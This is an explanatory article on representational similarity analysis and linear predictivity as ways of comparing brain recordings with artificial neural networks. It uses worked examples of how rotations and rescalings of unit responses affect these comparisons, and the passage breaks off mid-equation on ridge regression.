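# Representational similarity analysis and what rotation-blind comparisons of brains and neural networks miss

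## Response matrices and what a comparison can ignore

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is one of many methods for comparing the internal activity of two systems that receive the same inputs, such as an area of the human brain and a layer of an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists use these methods to judge how well an artificial network models a brain area, and to compare species. Machine-learning researchers use them to see how a network changes during training, or what difference its architecture makes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) counts more than thirty measures in that survey.

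Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that rotating the axes of one system's activity doesn't change the score on several of the most popular measures, including RSA. Two systems can therefore be scored as identical even if no single neuron in one behaves like any neuron in the other. Some researchers think a good measure should ignore rotations, while others think this discards something real about how brains and networks work.

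### The response matrix

Comparing two systems is hard because no list pairs the units of one with the units of the other. A unit is one measured channel of a system, which may be an artificial neuron, a biological neuron or a voxel. Two systems rarely have the same number of units. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) cites, as evidence against one-to-one matching, an estimate that the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ by up to a factor of two even between two people. When the numbers do match, as in two copies of the same artificial network trained from different random starting weights, the order of the units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one copy has no special relation to unit 17 in the other.

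Pairing brain responses with artificial neurons is even harder when the responses come from voxels. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal that depends on blood oxygen in each voxel, which *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* defines as a small box of brain tissue with sides in the range of millimetres. The signal mainly reflects the input to the neurons in the box and, to a lesser degree, their own firing. A voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains about 16,000 to 24,000 neurons, by the figures in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, so pairing it with an artificial neuron means matching the combined activity of thousands of cells to that of a single unit. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that matching voxels between two individuals can also be difficult, even within the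 same brain region, and generally requires a separate set of data.

A researcher shows both systems the same images, sounds or sentences and records each system's responses in a table called a response matrix, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. For example, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the human brain using 627 sentences. Each row in one table corresponds to the row for the same sentence in the other, but the columns are artificial neurons in one table and voxels in the other.

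Researchers choose how to reduce their data when filling in the table, and the comparison uses only the numbers that remain. Because a voxel's signal is slow and the sounds are short, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* reduces each voxel's response to a single number per sound, and averages the activity of the artificial units over time to match. De Varda and colleagues averaged each voxel's responses over repeated presentations of a sentence and kept only the voxels that responded most reliably.

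Each row of a response matrix is a response pattern, which is how all the units respond to one stimulus. A pattern is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so the whole matrix is a cloud of points, one for each stimulus. Each column gives the tuning of one unit, which is how its response varies from stimulus to stimulus. Tuning is the older idea in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, trace it to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that fired most for an edge at one orientation and less as the edge was rotated away from it. Photographs and sentences often have no single property against which to plot such a curve, but the column of responses still describes the unit's tuning.

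The two readings are linked because a unit's tuning is the projection of the cloud of points onto that unit's axis. Rotating the axes while the points stay fixed can change every unit's tuning without changing the cloud.

### Two units, four images

A system with two units and four images is small enough to work out by hand. The images are a face, a house, a face and a house together ("both"), and an empty scene ("neither"). The first unit responds with 2 to any image containing a face, and the second responds with 2 to any image containing a house. Here is the system's response matrix, along with two altered versions.

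| Image | Original | Rotated by 45° | Second unit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (2, 0) |
| House | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0, 6) |
| Both | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) | (2, 6) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the original, the four patterns are the corners of a square with sides of length 2. The diagonals, from face to house and from both to neither, have length 2.83.

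The rotation turns this square by 45 degrees about the corner where "neither" sits. Every side still has length 2 and every diagonal 2.83, so no distance between any two images has changed. The tuning has changed completely. The new first unit is the old first unit minus the old second, divided by √2. It goes up for a face and down for a house, and it does not respond at all when the two appear together. The new second unit is the sum of the old two, again divided by √2, and it responds to a face and to a house equally. Someone who recorded from these units one at a time would never find a face unit or a house unit. (A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so the −1.41 makes sense only for a quantity measured against a baseline, like an fMRI signal, or for the summed input to an artificial neuron.)

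Tripling the second unit's responses does the reverse. The first unit's tuning is unchanged, and the second unit still responds only to houses, but three times as strongly. However, the square becomes a 2-by-6 rectangle with diagonals of 6.32. The face image was originally as far from "both" as from "neither". It is now 6 from "both" and still 2 from "neither", so the images fall into two groups according to whether they contain a house.

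Neither alteration destroys any information. Adding the two rotated units and dividing by √2 recovers the original face unit, and dividing the tripled unit by three recovers the original house unit. The alterations change only how the information is distributed across units and how large the responses are.

### Four families of transformation

Each of these changes multiplies the response matrix X on the right by another matrix T, and the kind of matrix defines a family. A measure m is invariant to a family if applying any member of it to one system leaves the score unchanged, that is, if m(X, Y) = m(XT, Y) for every T in the family and every pair of systems X and Y. Such a measure cannot distinguish X from XT.

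| Family | New response matrix | Distances between patterns | Tuning of single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | XP, where P only shuffles the columns | Unchanged | Unchanged, but in other columns |
| Rotation | XQ, where QᵀQ = I | Unchanged | Mixed across units |
| Rescaling of single units | XD, where D is diagonal with positive entries | Changed | Same shape, different size |
| Any invertible linear map | XA, where A has an inverse | Changed | Mixed across units |

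The last two columns describe the general case, but there are exceptions, such as a rotation by 90 degrees, which moves tunings around and flips signs without mixing the tunings. "Rotation" here includes reflections, such as swapping two axes, so every reordering is a rotation. Rotations and rescalings are all invertible linear maps.

Two other changes cause less trouble. Multiplying all units' responses by the same number scales every distance by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, expect any similarity measure to be unaffected by this scaling. Adding a constant to all of a unit's responses shifts the cloud without changing the distances, and researchers often remove such shifts beforehand by subtracting each column's mean.

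Almost everyone wants a comparison to ignore reordering, and the small example shows why. If we swap the two columns of the original matrix, subtract the result from the original entry by entry, and take the square root of the summed squares, we get 4. A system that never responds to anything is also at distance 4 from the original, so plain subtraction rates it as close to the original as a relabelled copy. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, deal with this by searching a chosen set G of allowed transformations for the best fit, which makes the distance the minimum of ‖X − YT‖ over all T in G. The swapped copy is then at distance zero if G includes reorderings, as is the version turned by 45 degrees if G includes rotations. Harvey and colleagues contrast this approach with measures that skip the search and compare a summary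 that the unwanted transformations cannot affect, such as the table of distances between stimuli.

Even reordering units is not always harmless, though. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) raises pixel shuffling as a problem for measures that ignore all rotations. Shuffling an image's pixels reorders the units and destroys the picture's spatial structure, but the score does not change. When later stages depend on the layout of the units, their order is part of the representation.

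### Rotation and rescaling are different departures

The measures can only partly be ranked from strict to loose. Thobani and colleagues define one set of mappings as stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. By that definition, reordering is stricter than rotation, and rotation is stricter than the set of all invertible linear maps. But rotations and rescalings of units can't be ranked, because neither set contains the other. Turning the square by 45 degrees is not a rescaling of units, and tripling the second unit is not a rotation. A measure that ignores rotations is therefore neither stricter nor looser than one that ignores rescalings.

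Kornblith and colleagues observe that a measure invariant to both rotation and the rescaling of single units is also invariant to every invertible linear map. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which expresses any invertible matrix as a rotation, followed by a rescaling along the axes, followed by another rotation. In the example, rotating the responses by 45 degrees, tripling the second unit's response, and rotating back gives (4, 2) for the face, (2, 4) for the house, (6, 6) for both together, and (0, 0) for neither. The square has become a long rhombus, and both units now respond to faces and to houses. A measure that ignores each of the three steps cannot detect the result, even though both the distances and the tuning have changed.

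Measures built on distances ignore rotation but are affected by rescaling. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) instead constructs two measures that ignore reordering and positive rescaling but not rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls two networks weakly aligned when a linear map plus a constant shift turns one set of responses into the other, and strongly aligned when the individual axes match, possibly after reordering and rescaling.

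Godfrey and colleagues based their choice of what to ignore on how artificial networks are built. In many of them, each unit adds up its inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the numbers in the first table are such sums. ReLU doesn't change the tripled version, and the next layer can undo the tripling by dividing one set of its weights by three. In the rotated version, ReLU turns the house pattern from (−1.41, 1.41) into (0, 1.41), which is exactly half of the pattern for "both", (0, 2.83). Any weighted sum of the two units must now give "both" twice the value it gives the house, so no choice of weights in the next layer can recover the original face unit, which gave 2 for "both" and 0 for the house.

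They also tested this on a small image classifier with about 87 per cent accuracy. They applied either a random reordering with random positive rescaling or a random rotation at one layer, before the ReLU. Then they froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost significantly less accuracy after reordering and rescaling than after rotation.

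This gives some reason to treat rotation as a real change, but the reason depends on where in the network one measures. Kornblith and colleagues consider responses that feed into the next layer's weights with no ReLU in between. The next layer can then undo any invertible linear map A, including a rotation, by multiplying its weights by the inverse of A. So asking what the next stage could undo does not give a single family of transformations that every comparison should ignore.

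### Four answers

Researchers disagree about which of these changes a comparison should ignore. One view is that geometry matters, meaning the distances between patterns, so a comparison should ignore rotation but not the tripling of one unit's responses. Kriegeskorte and Wei argue that these distances are relevant because, under simple assumptions about noise, they determine how well a decoder can tell any two stimuli apart. A second view is that linear content matters, meaning whatever a weighted sum of units can express, so a comparison should ignore every invertible linear map. This view underlies the common practice of predicting brain responses by linear regression, which "rotates and scales the model responses" to fit the brain, as *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* puts it. A third view is that individual units matter. Khosla, Srivastava and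 colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, object that both kinds of method disregard the actual tuning of neurons, and ask whether that tuning is really arbitrary. Researchers who think it is not would ignore reordering, and perhaps rescaling, but not rotation. The last view is that function matters. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that two systems might score as highly similar while agreeing on only some of the features they compute, in which case no choice among the four families would settle whether they do the same thing.

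## The case for comparing geometry

The geometry view is older than brain imaging. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that a mental representation need not resemble the thing it represents, as long as the similarities among representations mirror the similarities among things. For example, Colorado and Wyoming have similar outlines, so a person's representations of those two shapes should be more alike than either is to their representation of Florida's. They called this a second-order isomorphism, because it matches one set of similarities to another instead of each representation to its object. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini turned the idea into a method for comparing brains with models, which they called representational similarity analysis. The 2008 paper has more than 3,300 citations, according to *The topology of representational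 geometry* (Brown and Farivar, 2025).

Part of RSA's appeal is convenience. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call it a "trick" that removes the need to match individual units between the two systems. Kriegeskorte, Jörn Diedrichsen and their colleagues also defend it on principle, based on what other neurons could read out of a population.

### From response patterns to a score

The researcher measures the distance between every pair of response patterns within each system and enters the distances in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). K stimuli give K(K − 1)/2 distances, so the face, the house, "both" and "neither" from the last section give six. The size of the table depends only on the number of stimuli, so a brain area with 300 voxels and a network layer with 4,000 units produce tables that can be compared entry by entry.

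The last section used Euclidean distance, the simplest choice, which is the square root of the summed squared differences across units. Many fMRI studies instead use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns across units. Correlation distance does not depend on how strongly the region responds overall.

Correlation distance is not exactly rotation-invariant. Calculating it involves subtracting each pattern's mean across units, which removes the pattern's component along the direction in which all units respond equally. A rotation can change that component. In the original two-unit system, the pattern for "both" is (2, 2), so subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0), and its correlation with any other pattern is undefined. After the 45-degree rotation, the face's pattern is (1.41, 1.41), so its correlations are undefined instead. With many units the change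 is rarely so drastic, but only rotations that keep the all-equal direction in place are certain to preserve correlation distances.

Correlation distance can also mislead when responses are weak. Two images that barely drive a region produce patterns that are mostly noise. The correlation between these patterns is near 0, so their distance is near 1, which suggests that the region distinguishes the images even if no decoder could tell them apart.

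Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to the noise. If Σ is the covariance of the noise across units, the squared distance between patterns rᵢ and rⱼ is (rⱼ − rᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (rⱼ − rᵢ), so a difference along a noisy direction counts for less. Tripling the house unit's signal leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged if the unit's noise triples too, but if the noise stays fixed, the distances grow just as the Euclidean ones did. So a rescaling changes Mahalanobis distances only if it alters the ratio of signal to noise.

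Noise also inflates all of these distances. Even if two images evoke the same true pattern, noisy measurements of it will differ, so the estimated distance will be above zero. Cross-validation removes this bias. The researcher measures every pattern in at least two independent runs, takes the difference between two patterns in each run, then multiplies the two differences unit by unit and sums the products. Noise in one run is unrelated to noise in the other, so it averages out to zero. Unlike a true distance, the estimate can be negative. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, favour the cross-validated form of the squared Mahalanobis distance, known as the crossnobis estimator.

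The bias can lead researchers to pick the wrong model. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) simulated four conditions that evoked no signal, only noise that was slightly correlated (0.15) between neighbouring conditions in the sequence. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and condition 3 with 4. The other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither was right, but with ordinary distances the first model won in 76.8 per cent of the simulations, because the correlated noise made neighbours look similar. With cross-validated distances, each model won exactly half the time. However, cross-validation makes the estimates less precise. With only two runs, it doubles the part of the variance that comes from noise alone, although this increase shrinks as the number of runs grows.

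### Comparing the tables

There are also several ways to then compare the two RDMs. The table below shows five of them for the two-unit example. Each row compares the original system with its altered versions. All rows use Euclidean distances except the last, which uses squared distances.

| Comparison of RDMs | Rotated by 45° | Second unit tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.56 |
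| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.87 |
| Kendall's τ_A | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.95 |
| Whitened cosine | 1 | 0.78 |

The Pearson correlation behaves as it should under the geometry view. It is 1 after the rotation, even though the rotation changes both units' tuning, and 0.56 after the tripling, which preserves their tuning.

In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the distances. fMRI may not reflect neural activity linearly, so a model can reasonably predict which distances are larger but not by how much. Spearman's coefficient is fairly high for the tripled system because the diagonals are still the longest distances. Kendall's τ_A is the number of pairs of distances that the two RDMs put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the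 total number of pairs. The original square has only two different distances, so only 8 of its 15 pairs have an order, and even an exact copy scores 8/15, or 0.53. Nili and colleagues still prefer τ_A when some models predict many equal distances, because other rank correlations score such models too highly.

The cosine treats each RDM as a long vector and measures the angle between the two. Unlike a correlation, it does not subtract the average distance first, so a distance of zero must mean that two patterns do not differ, which requires cross-validated estimates when the data are noisy. The whitened cosine also accounts for the dependence between entries of an RDM. The face–house and face–both distances use the same noisy measurement of the face, so their errors tend to be correlated. Diedrichsen and colleagues derive the covariance of these errors and correct for it. In their tests on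 normally distributed data, the corrected measure came close to the theoretical maximum power for telling models apart. Without cross-validation, the whitened cosine is identical to linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure from machine learning.

The rotation has no effect under any of these methods, but their scores for the tripling range from 0.53 to 0.95. An RSA score therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance and which comparison produced it.

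### How good is a good score?

Even the correct model would not score 1 against brain data, because the measurements are noisy and people differ. Nili and colleagues estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. They correlate each person's RDM with the average over everyone, which gives an upper limit that is slightly too high because the average includes that person. Leaving the person out of the average gives the lower limit. A model that scores between the two limits explains the data as well as we can expect.

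To test whether a model is related to the brain, researchers can shuffle the stimulus labels of one RDM many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a correlation as high as the real one. Comparing two models takes more care because the result might depend on the particular people or images in the experiment. A test across people supports a conclusion about new people seeing the same images. To generalise to new images as well, researchers bootstrap both the people and the images, resampling them with replacement, and measure how much the scores vary.

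Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, found that this double resampling gives the variance due to people, plus the variance due to images, plus three times the variance due to measurement noise. Resampling people alone gives the variance due to people plus the noise variance, and resampling images alone gives the variance due to images plus the noise variance. Their correction doubles the sum of these two single estimates and subtracts the joint one, which leaves each source of variance counted once. The uncorrected version overestimates the variance, so its errors are mostly failures to detect real differences between models.

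### What a downstream neuron can read

The main argument for ignoring axes is that a receiving neuron can produce the same output from a population's responses after they are rotated. A single neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs. If the response matrix is X and the weights are w, its output across the stimuli is Xw. If a rotation Q changes the responses to XQ, a receiving neuron with weights Qᵀw produces XQQᵀw = Xw. The new weights have the same overall length as the old ones, so the connections do not need to be stronger in total. If the noise is independent and equally large in every unit, it remains so after the rotation, and the output is equally reliable.

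In the two-unit example, a receiving neuron can read the face signal with weights of 1 and 0 before the rotation, and 0.71 and 0.71 after it. It can read a direction between two units as easily as one along a single unit's axis.

Unlike the rotation, tripling the house unit makes the patterns easier to tell apart, provided that the noise stays fixed. Suppose each unit adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the original system, the "face" and "both" patterns are 2 apart, and the best possible decoder confuses them about 16 per cent of the time. After the tripling they are 6 apart, and the error rate falls to about 0.1 per cent. A defender of geometry therefore ignores the rotation but not the tripling.

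The argument extends beyond pairs of stimuli. Once researchers fix the origin, for example by centring the patterns on their mean, the distances between patterns determine all their inner products, which in turn determine how well a weighted sum of responses can recover any property that varies across the stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that the same holds for nonlinear decoders that have access to every unit and can rotate and shift the responses themselves. Real noise departs from the argument's assumptions, because a neuron's variability tends to grow with its firing rate and noise is often correlated between units. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen address the first problem by transforming the firing rates, for example by taking square roots, and the second by using Mahalanobis distance.

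Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) state the underlying assumption explicitly in *Representational models*. They argue that a region's function depends on which features other neurons can read from the population, not on particular neurons having particular responses. They acknowledge that this leaves out which neuron does what, where the neurons are, and whether a few neurons or many carry a given feature. They say that whether this is an advantage or a disadvantage depends on the level of description a researcher wants.

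The geometry of response patterns contains more than a list of what can be decoded from them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe an fMRI study of colour by Brouwer and Heeger, in which both the primary visual cortex (V1) and a later area, V4, carried information about which colour a person saw. Only V4 had distances between response patterns that followed the way people perceive colours. A decoder that only identifies the colour could succeed in both areas and miss this difference.

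### From tuning to geometry, but not back

The tuning of all the units determines every distance, but different tunings can produce the same distances, as the 45-degree turn showed. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe two neurons whose responses to a turning edge rise and fall as sine waves, a quarter of a cycle apart. As the edge turns, the response pattern moves around a circle. If both curves shift by the same amount, each neuron prefers a different orientation. The pattern then starts at a different point on the same circle, but the distance between the patterns for any two orientations stays the same.

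Changes in tuning can also alter the geometry in ways that Fisher information, a standard measure of coding precision, doesn't capture. Fisher information measures how well a population distinguishes a stimulus from others very close to it. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that broadly and narrowly tuned populations can distribute this precision across orientations in the same way but have different geometries, because the distances between very different orientations depend on the width of their tuning curves. They recommend studying both tuning and geometry.

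Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen use a thought experiment to show what geometry leaves out. Each neuron in V1 responds to a small part of the visual field. Suppose someone secretly replaces a table of V1 responses with a randomly rotated version. The electrophysiologist would not recognise the data, because every channel would now respond a little to stimuli everywhere in the visual field. But linear decoding, RSA and the usual kind of penalised regression would all give the same results as before.

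The paper does not conclude that the rotation would be harmless in a brain. A receiving neuron probably has connections to only some of the neurons in V1. If a signal that was carried by ten cells is now spread over ten million, a neuron with a few thousand inputs may no longer be able to read it well. The linear-readout argument applies to a reader with access to the whole population, which a real neuron may not have. To work out what a more limited reader could extract, we need to know the tuning of the individual units and, if the reader connects only to nearby cells, their locations too.

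### Comparing what two systems can decode

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) extend the readout argument from one system to a comparison of two. They choose a target that assigns a number to each stimulus, such as +1 for images with a face and −1 for the rest. For each system, they find the weights that best reproduce the target, with a penalty on large weights. They then measure how well the two outputs agree and average the result over many targets.

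If the targets' values are uncorrelated across stimuli and have equal variance, the average agreement between the two systems' optimal readouts equals Tr(K_X K_Y), where K_X and K_Y are stimulus-by-stimulus matrices, one for each system. This average can be calculated without fitting any decoders. When the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, each matrix is proportional to the matrix of inner products between centred patterns, which contains the same information as the distances between them. Two systems with the same geometry therefore have optimal readouts that agree on every target.

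Harvey and colleagues also consider the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains between two systems after the best possible rotation. When it is small, the systems' optimal readouts must be close on average. The reverse is guaranteed only if the responses vary along few dimensions, so two high-dimensional systems can support similar readouts on average and still differ noticeably in shape.

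An average can also hide disagreement on particular tasks. On a poster about the same work, Harvey and colleagues compare two image classifiers, ResNet50 and AlexNet, on 1,000 photographs. Averaged over random divisions of the images into two groups, the agreement is 0.7. The poster also gives two example tasks, one about colour and one about telling animate from inanimate things. The agreement between two systems is 0.82 on one task and 0.63 on the other. Animals don't need to sort photographs into random groups, and if only a few distinctions matter for behaviour, a comparison that weights all possible distinctions equally may give the wrong answer about those few.

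### The founding experiments

The best-known early use of RSA compared humans and monkeys. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues published *Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey*, a study of inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. Four people viewed 92 images of objects during fMRI, with voxels 2 millimetres wide. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 neurons responding to the same images. The researchers could not have paired the voxels with the neurons, but they could directly compare the two RDMs, each with 4,186 distances.

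In both species, animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, and faces formed a smaller cluster among the animate objects. The two species' distances also correlated within categories, so the match did not come only from the broad division into animate and inanimate. This is good evidence that geometry can reveal a similarity where unit-by-unit comparison is impossible, though shared geometry can also come from confounds in the choice of stimuli.

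Geometry in IT is also related to behaviour. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge two objects as similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in human IT. IT predicted these judgments better than early visual cortex and a range of computational models did. However, people's judgments also separated human from non-human and natural from man-made things, divisions that were not prominent in IT.

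Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used RSA to test 37 computational models against human and monkey IT. Models that were better at categorising objects had RDMs more like those of IT. The best match came from a deep convolutional network trained on more than a million labelled images. Even this network did not fully explain the data until the researchers reweighted its features and added new ones that emphasised the divisions between animate and inanimate objects and between faces and everything else.

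The study's unsupervised models predate modern self-supervised networks, so its ranking of models is out of date and its conclusion about learning without labels applies only to the models of its time. The reweighting is still relevant because it changes the geometry, stretching some directions of the response space and shrinking others. A network that matches the brain only after reweighting has the right features in the wrong proportions, so on a strict geometry view its own representation does not match. Schütt and colleagues report that deep networks usually need such weighting to match brain responses well. They include it in RSA by fitting the weights on some people and stimuli and testing the result on others.

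### When each unit is an average of many neurons

The readout argument is about neurons, but much of the evidence comes from voxels. Averaging over the thousands of neurons in a voxel cancels response changes that go in opposite directions and keeps changes that the neurons share. The distances between voxel patterns might therefore be a poor guide to the distances between the underlying neural patterns.

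The two-unit example shows how large the distortion can be. Treat its units as neurons, and suppose that each voxel adds up their responses with weights drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. Let δ be the difference between two neural patterns. If the weights have mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared difference in one voxel is

σ²‖δ‖² + μ²(Σδ)²

where ‖δ‖² is the true squared distance and Σδ is the sum of the differences over neurons. For weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 1/2 and σ² is 1/12. Between face and house, one neuron goes down by 2 and the other goes up by 2, so Σδ is zero and the result is 0.67. Between "both" and "neither", the two neurons change in the same direction, Σδ is 4, and the result is 4.67. The true distances are equal, but the voxels make one squared distance seven times the other.

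Subtracting each pattern's mean across voxels corrects this by removing the second term in the formula, which comes from the average response that all voxels share. On average over random weights, the remaining squared distances are proportional to σ²‖δ‖², so their ratios are correct again. The difference between "both" and "neither" remains after the subtraction, even though it is a difference in overall activity, because voxels with larger weights respond more strongly to "both" than voxels with smaller weights do.

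The correction works when every weight is an independent draw from the same distribution, or when similar neurons form small clusters scattered at random. It fails when the brain arranges different features at different scales. In V1, neurons tuned to the same orientation sit together in narrow columns, while position in the visual field varies gradually across the whole area. A voxel averages over many orientations but only a small range of positions, so it loses much more of the orientation signal than of the position signal. Subtracting the mean cannot correct this imbalance, and researchers would need a model of the spatial layout.

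The 2008 comparison between humans and monkeys used correlation distance, which subtracts the mean automatically. Subtracting the mean breaks exact rotation invariance, but it also helps to explain how voxels and single neurons could show the same geometry. Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance, calculated after subtracting the mean, gives the same benefit without exaggerating the differences between weak patterns. No comparable correction recovers the tuning of individual neurons from their averages, which is a practical reason to compare geometry in fMRI data.

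### Ignoring distances too

Some researchers want comparisons that ignore more than rotation. Topology concerns features such as clusters, loops and holes, which survive when a shape stretches or bends. In topological RSA, Baihan Lin and Kriegeskorte transform the distances in each RDM before comparing them, so that researchers can choose how to weight geometry against topology. According to Brown and Farivar, the method was better than ordinary RSA at recovering topology in simulations, but no better at finding consistent signatures of brain regions across people in a visual fMRI study.

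Brown and Farivar think topology should be measured more directly. They sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a torus, the shape of a hollow doughnut, and flattened them into a ring. The Spearman correlation between the RDMs of the torus and the ring was 0.986, although a torus has two independent loops and a ring has only one. If the points were neural responses, the torus could represent two periodic variables and the ring only one. Their alternative, persistent homology, links points within a certain radius of each other, gradually increases the radius, and records which clusters and loops last longest.

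The high correlation reflects the distances correctly, because flattening the torus hardly changes the long distances around the main ring, which dominate the score. Losing the loop around the tube mainly affects short distances. A small change in geometry can therefore remove an entire variable from a representation.

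## The case for comparing linear content

Many researchers who use artificial networks as models of the brain see nothing wrong with reweighting a network's features to match the brain, though the geometry view counts the need for reweighting against the network. For these researchers, a network matches a brain area if a weighted sum of the network's units can reproduce each neuron's responses, whatever the weights. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues used this test in 2014 to compare deep networks with neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, and it has since become one of the most common ways to compare networks with brains.

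### One animal's neurons as weighted sums of another's

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) defends the approach by arguing that, because no two monkeys have identical brains, a model shouldn't have to resemble a monkey more closely than another monkey does. It proposes first finding out what kind of map relates the same brain area in two animals, then allowing the same kind of map between a model and an animal.

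For higher visual areas such as V4 and IT, researchers usually assume that this map is linear. If sⱼ(x) is the response of neuron j in the first animal to stimulus x, the response of neuron i in the second animal is

tᵢ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ(x)

where the weights aⱼᵢ are the same for every stimulus. One-to-one matching is the special case in which each neuron has a single nonzero weight.

One reason to choose linear maps is that downstream neurons can change their weights to compensate for any invertible linear map, not just a rotation. This extends the readout argument from the last section. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* concludes that two linearly equivalent areas support the same performance on every task when a linear decoder reads them. As the tripled house unit showed, this holds only if the noise changes along with the signal. The paper also lists support vector machines among the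 decoders that a linear map does not affect, but these machines choose a boundary by its distance from the data points, so stretching the space can change their answers.

Linear maps are also restrictive enough to separate one visual area from another. Visual areas transform their input nonlinearly, so no linear map turns V4 responses into IT responses. After the best linear map, one monkey's V4 responses are much closer to another monkey's V4 responses than to the first monkey's IT responses. A test that allowed any map would lose this distinction.

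The paper acknowledges that nobody had recorded enough neurons to establish that corresponding brain areas in two animals are linearly equivalent. It also gives reasons why linear maps may be too loose. Many V1 neurons respond to edges at particular orientations, but linearly mixing their responses can produce a population with no edge detectors. A linear map can also change what fraction of IT neurons prefer faces, even though regions rich in such neurons appear reliably in different individuals. The paper still argues that linear maps are a much better choice than one-to-one matching for areas like IT, and predicts that something in between will replace both.

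### Measuring linear predictivity

The score that researchers usually report is linear predictivity, which they calculate in four steps:

1. They show the same stimuli to the network and the animal, and choose a layer of the network. This gives a response matrix X for the layer and another, Y, for the brain area.
2. They use some of the stimuli to find the weights that best predict each neuron or voxel from the units in the layer.
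3. They apply these weights to the network's responses to the remaining stimuli, and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.
4. They divide each correlation by a noise ceiling and average over neurons or voxels.

The third step is necessary because a regression with thousands of units can fit almost any set of training responses. The fourth corrects for noise. Suppose that two independent measurements of a neuron's responses correlate at 0.64. A perfect model would then correlate with either measurement at only √0.64 = 0.8, so a model that reaches 0.6 gets a corrected score of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This ceiling accounts only for measurement noise. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* instead favours using how well one animal's responses predict another's as the ceiling.

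*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses this procedure to compare models with human fMRI responses and single-neuron recordings from macaques, testing every second layer of each model. It divides the images into ten parts and predicts the responses to each part from a regression fitted to the other nine. The regression penalizes large weights, and the strength of the penalty is chosen from 21 candidates separately for each voxel and neuron.

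Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) made linear predictivity a public benchmark in *Brain-Score*, which combines scores for several visual areas with a comparison of the models' and primates' behaviour. Brain-Score began with still images and the ventral stream, the chain of areas from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that it later added language regions. Brain-Score's original regression method, partial least squares, first compresses a model's units into a few weighted sums that vary together with the neural responses.

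Yamins and Nayebi list two main findings from this line of work. Networks that perform better on tasks such as recognising objects or words also tend to predict the brain better, and early, middle and late layers tend to match early, middle and late brain areas, respectively. The second finding makes it harder to dismiss high scores as the result of fitting with thousands of units, because the number of units alone would not explain why a particular layer fits a particular area best. However, untrained networks also predict brain responses well above chance, and modern networks with very different designs often get similar scores.

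### What ordinary and penalised regression ignore

Ordinary least-squares regression chooses the weights β that minimise ‖Xβ − Y‖², where X holds the model's responses. Its best fit stays the same if any invertible linear map A changes those responses to XA, because the weights A⁻¹β then give the same predictions: XAA⁻¹β = Xβ.

Ridge regression, the penalised form that most researchers use, minimises

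‖Xβ − Y‖² + α‖β‖²

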